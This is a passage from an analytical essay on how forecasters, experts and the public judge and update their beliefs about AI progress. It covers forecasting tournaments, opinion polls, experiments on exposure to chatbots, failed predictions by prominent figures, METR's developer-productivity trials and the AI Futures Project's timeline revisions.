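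Many other forecasters probably made one of his errors. When a score is low, a jump from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but on a steady curve it can take as much progress as a jump from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles every six months, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. After 18 months it has gained only 14 points. A forecaster who extends that average rate would expect about 25% a year later, but the score would be 64%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but a forecaster who expects large jumps only after seeing them will predict them too late.

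Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some reason to want the forecasts to look too conservative. The best evidence against his conclusion comes from Epoch AI, a research group that scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also almost exactly right on a set of open-ended machine learning problems. They predicted 88% on a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 80.9%. They underestimated progress on tests of cybersecurity and computer use.

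Most of these people had found the survey through a newsletter and social media accounts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That belief does not seem to explain their accuracy, because those in the group who gave later dates predicted at least as accurately. Someone can foresee next year's test scores and still think the scores are weak evidence of general ability. Even this group underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies, which it expected to reach a yearly rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual rate was $30.4 billion.

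### One surprise or many?

If today's forecast should equal the average of tomorrow's, many misses in the same direction can suggest that forecasters under-react, but this depends on when they made the forecasts. Forecasts made at the same time can all miss for the same reason. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Suppose a forecaster gave it a 30% chance of lasting, and would forecast too low on ten separate tests if it did. The chance of missing all ten was then 30%. If the tests had been independent, each with a 30% chance of a miss, it would have been about 6 in a million.

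Todd was roughly in this position. His early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is sensible when it's unclear which will hold. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend, and his forecasts improved. Several misses that come from one wrong guess about the pace count as about one mistake, if the forecaster corrects the guess once the evidence is in.

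The experts on the panel seem to have corrected more slowly. By November 2025 they could have known that the 2022 tournament forecasts were too low and that AI had won Olympiad gold years earlier than most expected. They then forecast a level of programming performance for the end of 2030 that a model reached within weeks. The following spring, they expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and most of that increase had happened before the survey closed. An outcome should exceed a good median forecast half the time, so three rounds of low forecasts in a row, in 2022, 2025 and 2026, would happen by luck about one time in eight. The size of the programming miss makes luck a less convincing explanation. Still, experts who forecast that a time horizon will more than double in eight months are hardly refusing to update.

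People who expect much more of AI also underestimate its progress. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. One signatory, the researcher Stephanie Chan, wrote that every few months she was "surprised again and again" at the speed of progress, however often she updated her predictions. By the averaging rule, she should keep predicting faster progress until her errors fall in both directions.

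By November 2026, AI progress had outpaced the forecasts of some of the best-known enthusiasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a system able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

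They may have revised their forecasts too far. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure at the low end would remove much of the reason for the revision. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that other forecasters brought their dates forward at about the same time. They were largely reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

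Under-reaction would be easier to tell from bad luck if forecasters said in advance how much a result would change their estimates. A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) did something like this. It asked experts on AI forecasting and superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. The estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. If that is the superforecasters' figure, they treated the milestone as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If such systems appear, a superforecaster whose estimate is still 8% will need to explain what else has changed.

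## What moves public opinion about AI capability

YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) is a one-question American poll dated November 21, the day after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. YouGov asked whether AI will be able to solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't. AI had already solved several by then, so a yes could come from someone who had read the news or from someone who expected such a result in 2050.

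Polls about AI often mix three things: what people think it can do now, what they expect it to do later, and whether they like it. A poll on one is a poor guide to the others, because someone can think AI is brilliant and still hate it, or change their mind about one without changing their mind about the rest.

### What the polls measure

Pollsters hardly ever ask what AI can do now. An exception is YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, based on a survey of 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026.

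| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, against the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, against the average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Thinking, against Donald Trump | 52% | 19% |
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

Two months after an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős, Americans were about evenly split on whether AI thinks better than the average person. Either answer could be reasonable, because "thinking" is a vague word. Someone who admired the proof could still answer "worse" because chatbots miss obvious things.

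The comparisons with politicians are even less informative about AI. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate it above Trump, and Republicans were more likely to rate it above most of the other public figures. The last three rows of the table avoid this problem, but they are still broad, and YouGov has no earlier round to compare them with.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 American adults surveyed in May 2025 thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They were right, but someone who believes this could think AI is nearly useless or better than most experts.

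In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

The three groups disagreed much less about the near future. The public's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3 hours, only slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' medians and double the time horizon in April. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median forecast for that milestone was ten years later. Experts also expected a slowdown, but a much milder one. The public's two medians may reflect different people's views, but they suggest that the public mostly accepts the current pace and doubts that it will last.

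Pollsters most often ask whether people like AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys that recruited people at random. He left out surveys of volunteers, such as YouGov's, because they can be badly biased. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one is up from about two to one in 2021.

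None of the questions Roser quotes is about what AI can do, and some of them mix beliefs that are hard to separate. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some respondents may expect extremely capable machines, and others may just think AI companies are reckless.

A question in an earlier Quinnipiac University poll (2026) comes closer to separating AI's capability from whether people like it. Pollsters asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Given that premise, 81% wanted both an AI and a human to read theirs, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI. A computer scientist at the university took this as a sign of distrust, and it may be. But someone who fully accepts the premise could still sensibly want both, because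 the AI and the doctor can make different mistakes.

Public opinion about AI has changed a great deal in five years, as measured by the balance of concern and excitement. It is harder to tell whether beliefs about capability have moved more slowly, because pollsters have not kept asking the same question about it. Among the public in the panel, the rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.07 of a level, but that rating is about society as well as capability.

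### Telling people what is coming

Telling people what experts expect might correct their underestimates of AI. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, for an article in The Journal of Politics called *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth saw no date.

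According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), seeing a date made little difference to when people expected job losses, or to their support for retraining programs and a basic income. Together, the three groups that saw a date worried slightly more than the group that didn't, but only the 2060 group worried significantly more on its own. This is odd, because a nearer threat ought to be more worrying.

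Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the 2060 forecast easier to believe. If so, their response was consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a forecast should move people only if they think forecasters tend to be right. Someone told in March 2024 that such machines were two years away had good reason to be unsure, and widespread job losses had not come by late 2026. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", but they didn't test whether people believed the forecasts, so the cause could equally be distrust of the message.

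Arguments haven't moved public opinion much more than dates have. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the chance again.

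At first, each argument came with counterarguments. After reading both, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, for an average rise of about 1.3%.

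Even this small rise is hard to interpret, because the answer format affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who picked from ranges started with much lower estimates than others, perhaps because two of the options were "under 1%" and "1–5%". The researchers also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

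The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. Participants were told that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, "e.g. 5%", but their own initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. As a reader of the post pointed out, some participants may have accepted the experts' figure and lowered their estimates toward it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found larger changes, but from weaker evidence. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns about AI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 of the roughly 180 audience members answered the same questions. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent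 disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%.

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting median was ten times that of AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The survey had no comparison group. Some may also have felt they ought to report a higher figure after an hour with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of an upward shift. This ratio compares the observed split, 29 people up and 6 down, with an even one. It makes luck an unlikely explanation but does not rule out social pressure.

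The most informative result is that people less familiar with the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is roughly what we would expect if people were responding to the arguments, since those who knew more about the subject were more likely to have heard them already.

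But neither study measured beliefs about capability. Respondents to the AI Impacts question had to assume that AI becomes very advanced, so their answers did not reflect any doubts about whether it will.

### Letting people use it

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave some people direct experience of using ChatGPT. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts, many of whom rarely or never used them. All of them had to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers randomly assigned 504 to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the other 537 not to.

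Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was no more likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology within five years. But they were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it.

The vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful, so the experience may well have raised their opinion of what it could do. Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask about that, though their experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of whether using a general AI system changes people's beliefs about its abilities. It also used a 2023 system. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the agents of 2026, which can work alone for hours, and asked people before and after what they think AI can do.

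Experiments have measured beliefs about AI capability on narrower tasks. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) paid people for correctly predicting whether ChatGPT would solve problems from an international school mathematics test. The 911 participants each predicted the result for one problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on another, and then predicted the first again.

ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and did about as well on the ones people find hard as on the ones they find easy. Participants expected it to struggle with the hard ones, as a person would, so they raised their estimates of its ability more when it solved a hard problem and lowered them more when it failed an easy one. The same assumption once led people to take skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

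If the public reasons this way about milestones, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI should greatly impress people who hear of it and know how hard it was. Seeing a chatbot fail to count the letters in a word should then undo much of the effect.

Some evidence also suggests that people learn less from a machine's successes than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of right and wrong predictions and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Participants responded most strongly to a good record when they thought it was a human's. People often see skill in a human's lucky streak, so this difference isn't necessarily a bias against AI.

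### Mistakes that stick in the mind

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested what happens when AI fails in ways no human would. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. The answers were all about equally useless, but some mistakes were easier to understand than others. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food.

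Strange mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's performance 80% more than reasonable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this a misjudgment, because most of Dewey's answers were good. The parents couldn't have known that from the mistakes alone, but they had no better grounds for thinking that strange mistakes came from a worse chatbot.

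Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find something similar in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, but mostly didn't. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, with the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

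People bid less after seeing the tool make more errors, but the difficulty of the diagrams it got wrong hardly mattered. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. There is therefore fairly good evidence that silly mistakes affect beliefs more than other mistakes do, but the evidence for behavior is mixed.

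Bids also fell less than the tool's face value did. At face value, a tool that fails one time in ten was worth 45 cents a try and one that fails half the time was worth 25 cents, but bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. This looks like the under-reaction found in other experiments, though participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted they could do it well.

### Exposure and older models

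Many people still have little direct experience of AI, although their number is falling. According to NORC (2026), the share of American adults who had never used it in their personal lives fell from about half in April 2025 to 38% in November. A February poll by YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (September 2026) found that 27% used it every day.

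In YouGov's July poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never did to rate it above humans for facts, for complex reasoning and for creativity. But heavy use may not be the cause of the higher ratings, since people who already think highly of AI have more reason to use it.

Exposure doesn't make the public as a whole like AI, since concern grew as use grew. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The British experiment found that using ChatGPT made people more favorable, so other influences, such as worries about jobs, may outweigh that effect.

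Another explanation is that people have tried different AI systems from the ones experts are talking about. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in April 2026 of a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". According to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), he thinks many people base their opinion on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

Access to AI is uneven. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at more than 50 million out of more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that in April 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much weaker model from the GPT-4o era, with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Someone who reasonably assumed that the voice version was the best one would have judged AI by a model about two years out of date.

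But better access alone might not change much. According to Axios, people most often use chatbots to look up basic information, which, like translating simple emails, gives them little chance to notice an improvement. OpenAI speaks of a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this is a way to avoid admitting that most people have no regular use for the product. He also expects advertising to pay for giving free users the latest models. If that happens and opinions stay the same, then older models were not the main reason opinions had failed to change.

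So far, the evidence for this explanation is subscriber numbers and anecdotes. Researchers could test it by giving a random group of free users the best available agent for a month, along with some realistic work.

### Distrust and indifference

Americans distrust AI companies. In a May CBS News poll (2026), 78% said the companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 78% said the companies wanted to replace workers with AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

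But these questions are about motives and conduct, and a person can think a company is greedy and still believe its results. In the CBS poll, 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Distrust is a good reason to discount an announcement that nobody outside the company can check, but a poor reason to discount the Riemann proof, which dozens of people outside Anthropic have checked. No poll or experiment cited here tests whether people who distrust AI companies respond less to their milestones, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

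The same is true of motivated reasoning. In a Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans said AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs, an uncomfortable belief for people who fear for their jobs and may prefer to think AI is overrated.

Finally, most people lose nothing by being wrong about AI. Paying them to be right doesn't seem to be enough to fix their judgment, since the participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers could earn money for accuracy and still expected it to struggle where humans do. But those participants already had the evidence, whereas people outside an experiment who have no stake in the answer may never look for it.

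## When enthusiasts' predictions fail

Unlike most of the public, people who build or finance AI follow the evidence closely, yet many of them also hold on to a belief after the deadline they predicted has passed. They should meet the same standard as skeptics and lower their confidence after a failure if a success would have raised it.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference, "People should stop training radiologists now," and said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), he gave ten years as the upper limit and compared radiologists to a coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and that nobody objected.

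The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The country has a shortage of radiologists, which following Hinton's advice would have made worse.

Hinton predicted that AI would do better than radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed because the radiology workforce grew, but hospitals might employ more radiologists even if AI did outperform them, because doctors order more scans or the law requires a human signature. Testing the prediction would require comparing AI and radiologists on the same work.

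According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton answered his critics in May 2025 by saying that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Some radiologists already work this way. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes one at Mayo who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

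"Wrong on timing" is one of the defenses Tetlock heard from his experts. Even Hinton's ten years were up by the end of 2026. Narrowing the claim to images isn't on Tetlock's list, but it similarly protects the belief by replacing the failed forecast with an easier one. Hinton may well have had images in mind, since that was where deep learning had succeeded. But his advice made sense only if AI could take over the whole job, and someone still has to train the radiologists who will work with AI.

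### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service in 2021. In April 2019, two years before the deadline, Jim Hackett, who had since become chief executive, admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" and blamed nobody else. In 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system.

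The same month as Hackett's admission, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road." He added that he is sometimes late but gets things done, which was the timing defense made in advance. A year later he wrote that the software still looked good for 2020 and that regulatory approval was "the big unknown", which is another defense on Tetlock's list, that the conditions for the forecast were never met. Tesla didn't carry paying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, when it started in Austin with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

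Waymo, a sister company of Google, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, the year Musk had named. Musk's forecast for Tesla was still wrong by about a million cars. Enthusiasts who cite Waymo to defend it are defending a different forecast, that driverless taxis would exist by 2020, which would have been right.

### What company leaders said about 2025

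AI Forecast Ledger also counts three well-known claims about 2025 as missed.

| Who and when | What they said | What they said later |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | In January 2026: perhaps by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | In June 2025: agents that do "real cognitive work" had arrived |
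| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | In three to six months, AI would be writing 90% of the code | In October 2025: already true at Anthropic and some of its customers |

Musk moved the date, and he had never said how anyone could tell whether AI was smarter than every human, so people can argue indefinitely about whether his prediction came true. Someone impressed by the Riemann proof could say he was only a year late. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

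Altman said "may", which makes his claim hard to refute, and the scorecard omits that word. Agents could do real work by mid-2025, but his later statement didn't address the economic half of his forecast, that they would materially change what companies produce. His next forecast, that 2026 would likely bring systems able to find "novel insights", was more accurate, judging by that year's results in mathematics.

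Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but most listeners would have assumed he meant code in general, and nobody has shown that AI was writing 90% of that by September 2025. He then defended the forecast by applying it to his own company and some customers. That narrower version came true by September 2026 at the latest, when Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to the company's securities filing.

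One of the scorecard's five settled forecasts, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, came true. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so this is weak evidence of how often enthusiasts in general are wrong.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had no products to sell, unlike company leaders, and who could see the results on their own screens.

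The researchers, who work at METR, recruited developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. Tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

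| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They needed about 119, and afterwards they thought they had needed about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even the low end would mean 102 minutes, well above both of their estimates.

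Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them wasn't written down. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also too optimistic about it, so they may have used it where it didn't help. Screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its work or doing nothing.

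It is less obvious why the developers didn't notice. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to compare tasks of different difficulty. The trial's margin of error implies that even perfectly timed results from a typical developer's 15 or so tasks would favor the real slowdown over the expected speedup by only about 3 to 1. That should have made them less confident of a speedup, though not necessarily convinced them of a slowdown. Yet their average estimate moved by only four percentage points, even though they had themselves reported the times that revealed the slowdown. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

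So "I use it every day and it makes me much faster" is weaker evidence than it sounds, even from an expert with no reason to exaggerate. The experiment doesn't show that AI was useless to programmers in 2025. The researchers thought it could well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better systems might help even these developers.

### What has changed since

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no effect.

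METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the experiment had started to lose the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Some developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, especially at the new rate of $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The first trial gives some reason to distrust developers' estimates of how much time AI saves, but a person is much less likely to be mistaken about a tenfold difference than about a 20% one.

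Self-reports have meanwhile become much more enthusiastic. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR considers the change in the value of their work more important, and the median answers for that were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both could be right. However, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey.

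METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they knew about the first trial and adjusted their estimates to account for it, though it admits that they may have overcorrected. If that is right, learning about other people's measured mistake tempered enthusiasm more than the developers' own experience had.

The newest experiment gave AI to every participant, which avoids the problem of people who refuse to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. Those randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This measures the improvement from one model to another, not the benefit of AI over no AI. But it suggests that skeptics who still cite the 19%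 slowdown as a fact about current AI are relying on old evidence.

### Forecasters who moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes updates when its forecasts change. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has since moved its dates later and then earlier again.

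| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect AI able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 |

The group added a note to the scenario in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later. These claims are consistent, though the note may look like an excuse because it came after criticism. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think AI will probably arrive after 2027. Readers who saw only the title could easily have missed the difference between the most likely year and the median.

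In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in. Most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions were on schedule, so they could have called it nearly right, but they led with the less favorable result.

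AI Futures Project wrote in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it had moved its predicted dates later partly because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before fully automating coding. In its next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved them earlier, noting that it had said it would update in both directions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began relying more on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what score on METR's time-horizon test would correspond to full automation (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

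In November, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, which Lifland and colleagues had come to doubt. They wrote that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

That is a large revision to base mainly on one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup in progress falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speedup, its own contribution would be about 1.3 times, instead of the 1.7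 that Lifland and colleagues used. Another of Lifland and colleagues' methods, which extends a trend in self-reported speedups, gives mid-2028, though they note that such reports may be too optimistic.

The group also wants AI companies to slow down, and an early date makes that case more urgent. But unlike most enthusiasts, it publishes enough numbers for critics to check whether its forecasts or its policy views came first.

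### Was early AI as overhyped as people remember?

Skeptics often treat current forecasts as the latest in a long series of exaggerations. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that history for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then investigating the risks of advanced AI, and went back to the original sources for many predictions.

He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people exaggerate even the hype of those years. The most embarrassing prediction of the period is probably one that *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, in 1970. It was that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines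 would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings.

Some early researchers did make optimistic predictions. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machine intelligence would grow explosively in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Other well-known researchers were much more cautious. In 1961 Claude Shannon suggested that problems such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer.

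The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in or close to the field. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. Only about a quarter held the view that people now remember as typical. But a majority expected human-level AI by 2022, which was too early, so the field as a whole was still optimistic.

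The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. Muehlhauser found few published forecasts of human-level AI from those years. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that inflated expectations could end in a collapse.

Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, and optimists may have had more reason to publish one. People then repeat the boldest forecasts for decades, and AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent ones today. Past failures are a good reason to doubt a confidently predicted date, but they don't show that experts have always expected AI soon and always been wrong.

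### Capability and adoption

Since 2022, most recorded forecasts of AI's capabilities have underestimated how quickly they would improve, but forecasts have often overestimated how quickly AI would change people's work. Examples include predictions about radiologists and robotaxis, and experts' predictions of a 38% or 39% time saving in METR's trial.

There are exceptions on both sides. *AI 2027* predicted faster technical progress than 2025 delivered. AI companies' revenue, which surely measures some kind of adoption, has grown faster than forecasters expected. However, forecasters surveyed in 2025 overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

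The contrast also partly reflects who made the forecasts. Most of the forecasts that underestimated progress come from surveys and tournaments, which record every participant's answer, while the best-known overestimates come from famous people speaking in public. If those people's forecasts of test scores had received as much attention, more capability forecasts might look like overestimates.

Still, there is good reason to expect adoption to lag. A system looking for a proof needs to succeed only once, as Claude did after 650 failed ideas about the Riemann zeta function, but a driverless car has to succeed on almost every trip. Employers and regulators must also accept a new system, and somebody has to fit it into existing work. If a technology must clear four such hurdles, and has an independent 80% chance of clearing each within five years, its chance of clearing them all in that time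 is only 41%. An enthusiast who considers only the technical hurdle will be about twice as confident as they should be.

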